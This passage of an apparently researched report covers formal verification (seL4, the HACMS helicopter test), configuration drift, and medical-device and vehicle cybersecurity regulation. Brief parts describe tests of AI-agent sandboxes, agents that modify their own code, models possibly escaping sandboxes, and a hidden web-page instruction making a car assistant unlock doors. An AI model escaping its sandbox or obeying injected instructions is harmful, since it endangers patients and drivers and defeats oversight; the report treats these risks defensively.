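Two other gaps matter more for cars. Heiser says the proofs apply only to a single processor core and don't yet cover the part of seL4 that limits each program's processor time. He expects the proof of that part in 2027. Until then, a carmaker needs other evidence that a voice assistant can't delay brake software running on the same chip.

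Buyers should also ask what a supplier means by "verified". Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the word can describe anything from a check that a program never divides by zero to a proof that it always follows its full specification.

### The HACMS helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Its flight computer controls the aircraft. A separate mission computer communicates with the ground, runs the camera and sends commands to the flight computer.

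In 2013, testers hired by DARPA took over the original version. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they chose. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that Boeing's engineers had been confident nobody could hack it.

Boeing's engineers then did most of the work of rebuilding the mission computer's software. They first put the existing software in a virtual machine on seL4, though this step added no security by itself. Next they split the software into parts and allowed only the communication that each part needed. They also rewrote the most important parts in a programming language that rules out some common errors. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher describes the result as two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, including the connections to the ground and the flight computer, and the other ran the camera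 software on ordinary Linux.

The testers spent six weeks trying to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them full administrator rights in the camera partition, as if they had already hacked the camera. They also had all the code and documentation, but they could not reach the flight functions or disrupt anything outside the partition. In February 2017, the team repeated the attack during a flight in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

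Together, the proof and the test are strong evidence because the proof covers attacks that the testers didn't think of, and the testers might have exposed a false assumption in the proof. Starting the testers inside the camera partition also tested isolation better than making them break in first, since they could spend all their time trying to get out.

DARPA goes too far in claiming that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the partition. According to the detailed 2018 article on the engineering, the connection between the proofs and the security of the whole system was still informal. The testers could also have sent false camera data through the permitted channel, and the mission software had to check that data itself. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on drones that threaten both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring alone.

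### Verified isolation in cars and medical devices

The Chinese carmaker NIO has since put seL4 into ordinary cars. Its ONVO L60, launched in 2024, runs an operating system built on seL4, and Heiser reports that NIO has extended it to updated versions of other models. In slides from 2024, NIO mentions more than 600,000 vehicles, but this figure covers its whole SkyOS family, most of which doesn't depend on seL4. The proofs apply to an L60 only if NIO uses one of the verified configurations, which is hard to do because a car's central computer normally has several cores.

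*The seL4 Microkernel* (VanVossen, Millwood and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for military ground vehicles that runs large existing programs in separate virtual machines on seL4. DARPA says it has also applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

There is less to report for medical devices. In February 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security awarded Adventium Labs $2.2 million for the ISOSCELES project, according to Citeline's *US Homeland Security-Funded Project Aims To Solve Medtech Cybersecurity Problem*. The project produced a general design that separates a device's functions, so that a flaw in its wireless software, for example, is less likely to affect the part that delivers a drug. Manufacturers can build on this design, but it doesn't show that the separation holds in any particular pump. An infusion pump should be easier to divide than a helicopter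 because it does fewer things. The cost of certifying new software may be a bigger obstacle than producing the proofs.

### Why a passed test goes out of date

Configuration drift is the gradual change of a system's settings from those that were tested. Suppose the hospital in the example tests its agent before turning on auto-programming for the pumps. The records interface has no link to the pump server yet, so the chains connect only three pairs and the agent can't reach the pumps. A month later, the hospital adds that link and the number of pairs rises to seven. The test result is now wrong because the agent can reach the pumps, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

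Staff can also introduce errors that an inspection won't find. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that its permissions apply at several levels, with complicated rules for which level takes priority. A user can easily write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended. An automated audit may accept it, because the audit can't compare the rule with the user's intention.

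New software versions cause similar problems. Pirch and colleagues point out that OpenClaw and similar agents can also install new skills or modify their own code, so the agent in use may differ from the one that was tested. NemoClaw reduces this risk by storing its settings where the agent can't change them. Wang and Zheng's sandbox won't start if the computer's Linux kernel is too old to support all of the sandbox's protections, so an administrator will notice the problem.

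Even a proof can go out of date. Researchers calculated the longest time that seL4 could take to respond, which matters for urgent tasks such as braking. Heiser explains that the analysis became outdated because it applied to processors that are now mostly obsolete and Arm had stopped publishing the timing figures needed to repeat it. The researchers recently redid the analysis for a different family of processors.

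If an agent fails to get out of a sandbox, the sandbox may be sound, or the model may not have been good enough to find a hole that a newer model might find. Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on IronClaw with two other models, including GPT-5.5, and most still worked, though some needed different wording. Those attacks mainly tested the software around the model. A test that relies on the model failing to escape is more likely to become outdated when the hospital switches models. Testers can partly avoid this by working from inside the sandbox themselves, as they did in the helicopter's camera partition.

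In 2026, several AI laboratories found that they had misconfigured their test environments and left them open to real networks. These laboratories had plenty of technical expertise, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its own sandbox is closed just because it was designed to be.

Some checks are easy enough to repeat often. A hospital can recompute the chains whenever someone changes a rule. It can also run a small program on the agent's machine that tries a forbidden connection every night and alerts staff if the connection succeeds. The target should be a spare pump or a stand-in computer, not a device that is treating a patient. A carmaker can run the same kinds of checks on a test vehicle before it signs each update. Penetration tests take more work, but they are worth repeating whenever an agent gets a new model, new tools or access to another system.

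## What do medical regulators require?

Regulators in the US and the EU require manufacturers to protect medical devices against attack, but most of the detailed US advice on access limits, testing and logging is not binding. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for devices that can connect to the internet, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patient records. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already applies, and the AI Act will add requirements for many devices that contain AI. Most of these rules don't cover an AI agent that isn't a medical device.

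The position in early October 2026 was:

| Rule or document | Status | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding since March 2023 | Manufacturers applying to the FDA to sell or change a connected device |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | Device manufacturers |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Device manufacturers |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Hospitals, insurers and suppliers that handle patient records for them |
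| Update to the HIPAA Security Rule | Proposal | The same organisations |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Mainly device manufacturers |
| EU AI Act, duties for AI in medical devices | Law, but applies from 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers and hospitals |

### Section 524B

Congress passed section 524B in December 2022. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, defines a "cyber device" as one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port counts as able to connect, even if technicians use the port only briefly for repairs.

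A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- It must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must make patches available. Known unacceptable flaws need patches on a regular cycle. Critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks need them as soon as possible.
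- It must provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

When somebody finds a flaw in widely used software, the manufacturer can use the list of components to quickly look up which of its devices contain that software. The list doesn't show what a device does, so one for the Contec monitor might not have revealed its hidden function.

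FDA counts update servers and connections to hospital networks among the related systems. The second duty is legally binding, and a manufacturer that fails in it commits a prohibited act.

Section 524B applies only once a manufacturer applies to the FDA for authorisation. A pump authorised in 2015 isn't covered until its manufacturer seeks authorisation for a change, although the FDA keeps its general powers over the safety of older devices. Many of the unpatched devices in hospitals are probably not covered for the same reason. Under the law, manufacturers only have to make patches available, and hospitals don't have to install them.

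### How the FDA reviews security

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor update to match the FDA's new rule on quality management. That rule is binding and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to manage risks and check that a device's software suits its intended use. The guidance only recommends ways to meet the law.

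A manufacturer can legally use methods other than those in the FDA's guidance, but doing so is risky because it still has to convince the agency. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. The agency could ask for more test data and would probably refuse authorisation if the data were inadequate.

#### Threat modelling

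Threat modelling means working out what an attacker could do to a system and choosing defences. In their threat models, FDA recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, block or resend messages. A pump manufacturer therefore shouldn't rely on the hospital's firewall. If an attacker records a genuine command to raise a dose and resends it an hour later, the pump itself should reject the copy.

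The FDA also wants a security assessment separate from the usual safety assessment. Engineers can often use past data to estimate how frequently a part will break, but they can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is. The FDA therefore recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit each flaw. For example, a rare sequence of button presses might make a monitor restart. This might happen by accident once in several years and do little harm, but an attacker who knows the sequence could make the monitor restart continuously.

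#### Architecture views

FDA recommends at least four kinds of "architecture view", which are diagrams with explanations:

- The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to, including update servers, cloud services and the hospital network.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the system prevents or responds to an attack that could injure several patients at once.
- The updateability and patchability view follows a software update from the manufacturer's server to the device.
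- Security use case views show how the system protects particular functions, such as programming a dose or sounding an alarm, in different states such as start-up and standby.

The risk of harming many patients at once matters because hospitals plan their staffing around machines failing one at a time. In the FDA's example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together, and there aren't enough staff to watch every patient. A hijacked pump server could be worse, because it can send settings to many pumps.

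For each view, FDA suggests documenting every communication path between two parts of the system, including paths through a third. It also suggests listing unused connections and dormant functions, and showing that nobody can activate or misuse them. This would help reviewers find the indirect routes they miss when they approve network rules one at a time. But the manufacturer can't document an AI agent that the hospital connects two years later, so the hospital still has to trace the routes in its own network.

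#### Security controls

The guidance groups security controls into eight categories:

| Category | Example of what the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Authentication | An insulin pump can verify that glucose readings come from the right sensor |
| Authorisation | Someone who steals a patient's login can't use it to change a dose |
| Cryptography | Breaking into one device doesn't reveal the keys of others |
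| Code, data and execution integrity | The device refuses software without a valid signature |
| Confidentiality | The device protects keys and other data whose disclosure could harm patients |
| Event detection and logging | The device records login attempts and unusual traffic |
| Resiliency and recovery | The device can withstand a network outage |
| Updates | The manufacturer can release security patches separately from new features |

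For authorisation, FDA recommends least privilege and "deny by default", the principle behind an allowlist. The agency also notes that cryptography can show that nobody altered a message, but not that its contents are valid. It therefore recommends checking, where appropriate, that incoming values fall within safe limits.

#### Testing and logging

FDA recommends four kinds of security test:

- Tests of security requirements show that the manufacturer implemented each one.
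- Threat mitigation tests check that the controls work against the threats in the architecture views.
- Vulnerability tests look for known flaws, weak passwords and errors caused by malformed data. They also look for small flaws that an attacker could combine.
- Penetration tests should come with a report on how independent and skilled the testers were, how long they worked, and what they tried and found.

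If a manufacturer hires outside penetration testers, the FDA asks for their original report, not just a summary. Having the original makes it harder for the manufacturer to hide an awkward finding. The FDA also recommends testing at regular intervals after release, such as once a year.

FDA recommends that devices log security events such as changed settings, login attempts and requests to unknown destinations. The device should be able to store these logs elsewhere, so that an attacker who takes over the device can't simply erase them. The manufacturer should also explain how monitoring software can read the logs.

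The FDA recommends weighing the benefits and risks before letting a security event affect a device's normal operation. For example, an attacker could easily stop an infusion pump that was designed to stop whenever it detected a suspicious login.

### What the FDA leaves to the hospital

FDA's guidance is for manufacturers. It suggests that they give hospitals the information needed to divide their networks, but it doesn't cover how a hospital should divide its own. The instructions could list each network port, what it does, whether it sends or receives data, and which destinations the manufacturer approves. They could also include network diagrams and recommended firewall settings.

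A hospital could turn such a list into an allowlist with little extra work. It would still need to check the list, since Contec's manual included the address that caused concern. The hospital also has to decide which devices share a zone, who can log in and who reads the logs.

Manufacturers can transfer some security risks to the hospital, but the FDA recommends doing so only when they understand the risk and have explained it properly. They should also consider whether the user can manage the risk, especially when the user is a patient at home. When support for a device ends, the manufacturer may stop supplying patches, leaving the hospital to protect or replace the device. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain in advance how they will transfer this risk.

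### Changing a model after authorisation

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get certain future changes to a device approved in advance. *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the FDA proposed these plans for AI software in 2019 and finalised its guidance on them in December 2024. The plans are optional, but without one, a manufacturer may need to submit a new application before releasing an improved model.

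Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that finds tumours on scans, and expects hospitals to buy new types of scanner. Its plan could say that it will retrain the model on images from those scanners, and release the new version only if that version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make that change without another application. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to make the program recommend treatments.

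This works well when engineers can describe both the change and a passing result in advance. It would be much harder for a general clinical agent, because good performance on a list of test cases is a less reliable guide to how the agent will handle the next unusual patient.

Under its cybersecurity guidance, FDA also accepts less security documentation when a manufacturer has to apply for a change that is unlikely to affect security. One example is a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections the same. This is reasonable for most software that reads medical images, but it may not be for a language model, because a new version could be easier to hijack through prompt injection even if its connections haven't changed.

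The FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It said in a bulletin that the final version would recommend what to include in an application and how to manage a device from design through maintenance. According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency asked for comments on its approach to performance monitoring and on whether its advice about generative AI was adequate.

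The guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026. A year earlier, MedTech Dive reported that it was on the FDA's second-tier list, to be completed if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for the fiscal year to September 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, on which it has published a discussion paper. The FDA may still drop a top priority. When it published the previous year's list, it dropped four documents that had been top priorities the year before.

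### HIPAA and patient records

The FDA generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct threat to a device's safety. HIPAA deals with that problem. Its Security Rule covers electronic patient information and applies to hospitals, insurers and "business associates", such as a software company that handles a hospital's records.

Two parts of the current rule are especially relevant to AI agents. The access standard requires a hospital to limit access to the people and software programs it has authorized. Each user needs a unique identifier, and the hospital must have a procedure for getting essential information in an emergency. The audit standard requires the hospital to record and examine activity in systems that contain patient information.

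An agent needs its own permission to access records, and the hospital should be able to see what it did. If the agent works through a doctor's account, the log may show only that the doctor opened 200 records. Giving the agent its own identity lets the hospital distinguish its actions from the doctor's. The HIPAA Security Rule doesn't prescribe a design, so one hospital might give an agent access to a single patient's notes while another lets it search the whole database.

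The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version in January 2025. It would require hospitals to segment their networks. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* lists other proposed requirements:

- stronger requirements for encryption and for logging in with more than one form of identification
- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
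- written confirmation, at least once a year, that business associates have the required protections.

A network map would help hospitals find indirect routes between an agent and a pump. But none of these proposals is binding yet. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the new date is an estimate and HHS could delay the rule again or change it.

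### The gap for AI agents

Section 524B and the FDA guidance apply only to medical devices, not to record-keeping or administrative software. An agent that does this kind of work can therefore reach the same network as a pump with far less outside review:

| Requirement | New networked infusion pump | AI agent that isn't a device |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews its security before sale | Yes | No |
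| Section 524B requires a plan for security flaws | Yes | No |
| Section 524B requires a list of software components | Yes | No |
| HIPAA requires limits on access to patient records | Yes, if it handles them | Yes |
| FDA reviews whether it is safe and effective | Yes | No |

HIPAA reduces risks to patients' privacy but does little to prevent incorrect medication orders. Suppose an agent drafts medication orders and copies a dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5. It opened only the records it was allowed to open, and the log is complete, so the hospital may have fully complied with the Security Rule. The wrong dose can still reach the pump if the doctor approves the order without noticing the error.

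FDA warns that an attacker could use non-device software to interfere with a medical device, and recommends that the device's manufacturer defend against this. The pump manufacturer may therefore add dose limits, but section 524B places no matching duty on the agent's supplier. A hospital can partly make up for this by asking the supplier, in its contract, for a threat model, a list of components and the original penetration test report.

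Whether the FDA regulates an agent as a device depends on its intended use. The FDA would be more likely to regulate the same agent if the supplier sold it as a tool for choosing doses.

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation is binding on manufacturers that sell devices in the EU, including software that counts as a device. Its safety requirements contain three main security duties:

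- The manufacturer must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security.
- It must design the device to protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended.
- It must state the minimum hardware, network and security measures needed to run the software as intended.

The third duty resembles the FDA's suggestion about ports and firewalls, but the EU requires the manufacturer to provide the information. The regulation is much less specific than the FDA about how to do this, and it doesn't list eight categories of control or require a diagram of harm to several patients.

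### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A medical device is generally high-risk if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and needs an outside assessment before sale. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that include:

- **Logging:** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.
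- **Human oversight:** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and intervene. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state.
- **Cybersecurity:** The system must resist attempts to change its behaviour or output. Where relevant, this includes attacks on the training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

For software that reads medical images, the safe state may be to have a radiologist read the scan. An insulin controller needs a fallback, such as returning to the preset rate.

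These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to high-risk AI in products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

The delay for products is one year, because their original date was 2 August 2027. Team-NB, an association of the organisations that assess medical devices, also describes a one-year extension. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) gives the original date for products as 2 August 2026, which would make the delay two years, but that date applied to the list of high-risk uses.

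The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users, automates work or adds convenience doesn't count, even inside a regulated product. A chatbot that helps nurses search a pump's manual would probably fall outside the definition. So would an agent that only books appointments, which leaves a gap in Europe similar to the American one.

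### Have medical devices moved within the Act?

Annex I of the EU AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, but apply to products in Section B only through each product's own law. The European Parliament tried to move medical devices to Section B, but they remain in Section A.

IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes the Parliament's position of March 2026, which would have moved the Section A products into Section B. But the final agreement left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, had wanted all the requirements to come through the device rules. It complained that industrial AI was exempted while medical devices were not.

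The difference may matter less than that complaint implies. According to Team-NB, moving the devices would only have transferred the AI Act's requirements into the device rules, and manufacturers can still have compliance with both sets of rules checked in one procedure. The EU also allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

The arrangement could still change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal, separate from the Omnibus, that would revise the device rules and make them the primary framework.

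Cars are in Section B, so the AI Act reaches them only indirectly. The Act amends the EU's regulations on vehicle approval, as its full title in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those regulations. But a carmaker doesn't have to follow the AI Act's logging or oversight articles directly for AI used as a safety component in a car.

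## What do vehicle regulators require?

Carmakers in the EU, Japan and China need official approval of a new model's cybersecurity before they can sell it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, and federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. A UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, but neither binds a carmaker yet.

### Type approval and self-certification

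Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a new model to a government authority. The authority, or a testing company it appoints, examines documents and sample cars. If the authority approves the model, the manufacturer can sell every car built to that design. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so the manufacturer needs only one.

This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but a lenient authority could let a weak design into many countries. UN guidance includes a partial safeguard for cybersecurity approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, an authority should share its cybersecurity information with the others at least 14 days before granting its first approval. The others then have 14 days to comment.

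The US does not approve new cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the cars later and order a recall. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A brake standard can do this by setting a stopping distance, which a manufacturer can measure. It is harder to write an objective test for whether a company looks for security flaws carefully enough. As a result, US regulators review the security of a new infusion pump before it is sold, but they do not do this for a new car.

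### Regulation 155 on cybersecurity

UN Regulation 155 came into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires an approval authority to first audit the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, the processes the company uses to find and deal with risks during development, production and use. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The authority then checks that the manufacturer has used those processes to assess the risks to each vehicle model, protect it and test the protection.

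An annex lists threats and the mitigations that go with them. Some examples are:

| Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|
| Forged messages | The vehicle checks that the messages it receives are genuine and unaltered |
| A flood of messages that blocks communication | The vehicle detects the attack and recovers |
| A tampered software update | The manufacturer uses secure update procedures |
| Malicious third-party software | The manufacturer assesses the software's security and protects it against changes |
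| An attack through a USB or diagnostic port | The vehicle has security controls on its external connections |

A manufacturer must use the listed mitigations that are relevant to its risks, or another suitable one if those aren't enough. It must also secure any part of the car set aside for running aftermarket software, which in practice calls for something like a sandbox. Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the design, including whether to use a gateway or a hypervisor, and has to convince the authority that it works.

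The original list dates from 2020, before carmakers started putting language models in dashboards, so it doesn't include prompt injection. The manufacturer must still assess risks that aren't on the list. If its assistant can unlock the doors, the assessment should cover the risk that a hidden instruction in a web page could make it do so. An auditor who works only from the list might not notice if that risk is missing.

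The duties continue after sale. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, be able to analyse those attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also deal with new threats within a "reasonable" time, which the regulation doesn't define in days. In the PerfektBlue case, the fix may have taken almost a year to reach some cars. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate.

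### How ISO/SAE 21434 supplies the method

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't explain how to do one. Most carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard published in 2021. It isn't compulsory under the regulation, but the UN's guidance on Regulation 155 refers to it.

The standard's threat analysis might treat an attack on the brakes like this:

| Step | Example |
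|---|---|
| Decide what needs protection | The brake unit must act only on genuine commands |
| Describe the possible damage | The car fails to brake on a motorway |
| Rate the impact | Severe, because people could die |
| Trace the attack path | Bluetooth, then the entertainment unit, the gateway and the brake unit |
| Rate how feasible the attack is | Low, because the attacker must be nearby and also needs a flaw in the gateway |
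| Decide what to do about the risk | Reduce it by adding authentication codes to brake commands |

Engineers can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the car that an attacker would need. The FDA gives similar advice for medical devices. These ratings can quickly become outdated. If someone publishes a working tool for the Bluetooth attack, a beginner may be able to do what once took an expert several months, so the manufacturer has to repeat the analysis.

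### Regulation 156 on software updates

UN Regulation 156 requires a similar audited system for software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it changes anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended. An identification number for the approved software lets an inspector check which version a car is running.

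The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering. If a remote update fails, the car has to return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The car needs enough battery power to finish the update, and it must prevent driving while the update is running if that would be unsafe.

These rules are easier to apply to a new door-lock function than to a retrained driving model, because the retrained model might have the same connections and still behave differently at a junction. The UN working group on automated driving has listed system updates, and the thresholds for them, as topics for later, according to another GlobalAutoRegs page.

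### China's standard sets more of the tests

China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and, from January 2028, will also apply to types already on sale. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system. It also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and methods for testing them. For example, the vehicle must divide its internal network into zones and refuse requests between zones by default.

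This gives Chinese regulators a more definite way to check access limits. A tester can send a forbidden request from the entertainment zone and see whether it gets through. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer could use the same separation or argue for a different design. The Chinese approach is probably better at catching careless manufacturers, but it may be slower to catch new kinds of attack because officials have to revise the tests first.

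### The two UN instruments on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems. The technical requirements are intended to be the same, but the two belong to different treaties:

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, for countries that accept each other's approvals | 1998 Agreement, which also suits countries with self-certification |
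| Status in early October 2026 | In a six-month period for objections | Established on 24 June 2026 |
| When it binds carmakers | From about 30 January 2027, in countries that apply it | Only when a country writes it into national law |

Many accounts describe both as "adopted". Both passed the vote, but the word is misleading for Regulation 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) explains that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and that it would enter into force on the day it is adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected entry into force "in roughly one month", but the objection period was only just starting by then.

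UNECE inserted the number 185 in June, according to its *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The number is still in square brackets in the July notice, as it would be for a draft.

No country applies Regulation 185 yet. When it enters into force, it will apply in every country or bloc that belongs to the 1958 Agreement, except those that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date. Members include the EU, Japan, the UK and Australia, though Australia doesn't issue type approvals. The US, China and Canada aren't members.

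UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted for the Global Technical Regulation: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A vote in favour doesn't change national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give the forum written reasons if it can't. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

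Local law will still matter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. EU law can make a UN regulation mandatory or accept it as an alternative to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate authorisation and licensing. China's representative told UNECE that the country's own regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

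### What the manufacturer has to do

An automated driving system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It must obey traffic rules, not cause collisions, and try to make unavoidable collisions less severe. Sidley points out that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. The manufacturer must describe the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive, and show that it is safe in those conditions.

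The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety from development through to use on the road, including safety requirements for parts from suppliers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, complained that the January draft didn't specify how often audits should happen and was unclear about the auditors' qualifications.

The manufacturer has to combine simulation, closed-track tests and tests on real roads, and show that its simulations are realistic enough to rely on. If a simulated car stops in 20 metres on a wet road but the real one needs 25, the simulation will miss some collisions. Under draft guidance, manufacturers would judge test coverage by the driving environment, the types of scenario, the skills tested and the traffic rules, because none of these is enough alone. The guidance also says that people who test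 the system as users shouldn't all be engineers.

The car must store safety-related data about the automated system, protect the data from tampering and make it available in a standard format. Investigators may need this data to find out whether the system or a person was driving before a crash.

The manufacturer must monitor how the system performs on the road, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. It should also use what it learns to update its hazard assessment.

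The draft distinguished "critical" and "significant" occurrences. Its thresholds included an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow. The Alliance objected that someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured. It also said a minor bump can disable a sensor and leave an automated car needing a tow. Both objections are reasonable, but a threshold that excludes minor crashes will also exclude some early warnings of serious ones.

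The reporting thresholds depend partly on when a vehicle's crash recorder is triggered. Two industry associations warned that triggers such as sudden braking are unreliable signs of a crash in lorries and buses.

Some of the rules cover behaviour that a simple distance check would miss. An automated system needs a way to respond to police and other road safety officials, for example when they tell it to give way. Under draft guidance, the manufacturer could have a remote operator handle these instructions.

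The rules mainly cover safe driving, so Regulation 155 is still more relevant to limiting who can reach the car's controls. UNECE's working group has left remote assistance and connectivity for later. This is a significant gap because an attacker could also use a remote operator's connection.

### What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Under the new UN rules, the manufacturer must show in its safety case that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk.

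Suppose a manufacturer claims that its shuttle, travelling at up to 40 km/h, can always stop for a person standing in its lane, including at night and in rain. It offers two pieces of evidence:

- In tests on dry nights, the shuttle detected a person at least 30 metres away.
- In tests on wet days, it stopped within 25 metres of detecting a person, including half a second to respond.

The manufacturer argues that the shuttle will stop in time because it detects a person 30 metres away and needs only 25 metres to stop. Both tests may be sound, but neither took place on a wet night, and an auditor could ask for a test in those conditions. If the shuttle then detects the person at only 20 metres, it will still be moving at about 20 km/h when it hits them. The manufacturer would have to improve the sensors, keep the shuttle off the road on wet nights, or limit its speed to 35 km/h, which would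 be just slow enough for it to stop in time.

An auditor can also challenge a safety case by asking:

- whether the evidence supports the claim, or only a narrower one
- whether the manufacturer left out any hazards
- whether two supposedly independent safeguards could fail for the same reason
- whether the tests used the software version that is going on sale
- what result would have made the manufacturer conclude that the system was unsafe.

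The UN rules let an authority run its own confirmatory tests. Under a guidance proposal, the assessor could pick scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, including some at or beyond the limits of the system's intended conditions. If the system contributes to a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and show that it has been addressed before approval.

### Safety cases or fixed tests?

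The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. The argument for this is that no practical list of tests can cover everything a car might meet, and a manufacturer that knows the list can tune its system to pass. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why its tests are enough for its design and the roads its cars will use, and that explanation can change as the technology does.

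Even deciding what the system must respond to is difficult. In May 2026, UNECE's experts postponed a decision on a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of a road user. The draft already described how some animals behave, but a few experts asked whether the wider definition would require cars to respond to insects.

The Alliance supported adopting the Global Technical Regulation and called the safety case a valuable tool, but objected to the draft's detailed documentation requirements, vague thresholds and review before sale. It argued that nobody can yet measure whether a system matches a "competent and careful" driver, and that the rules don't specify how many scenarios are sufficient. The result also depends on the reviewers' judgement. According to the Alliance, no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft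 called for. As a lobby group, it has an interest in avoiding approval before sale, but its point about reviewers is hard to dismiss, because a safety case can run to thousands of pages and the manufacturer knows the system much better than the auditor does.

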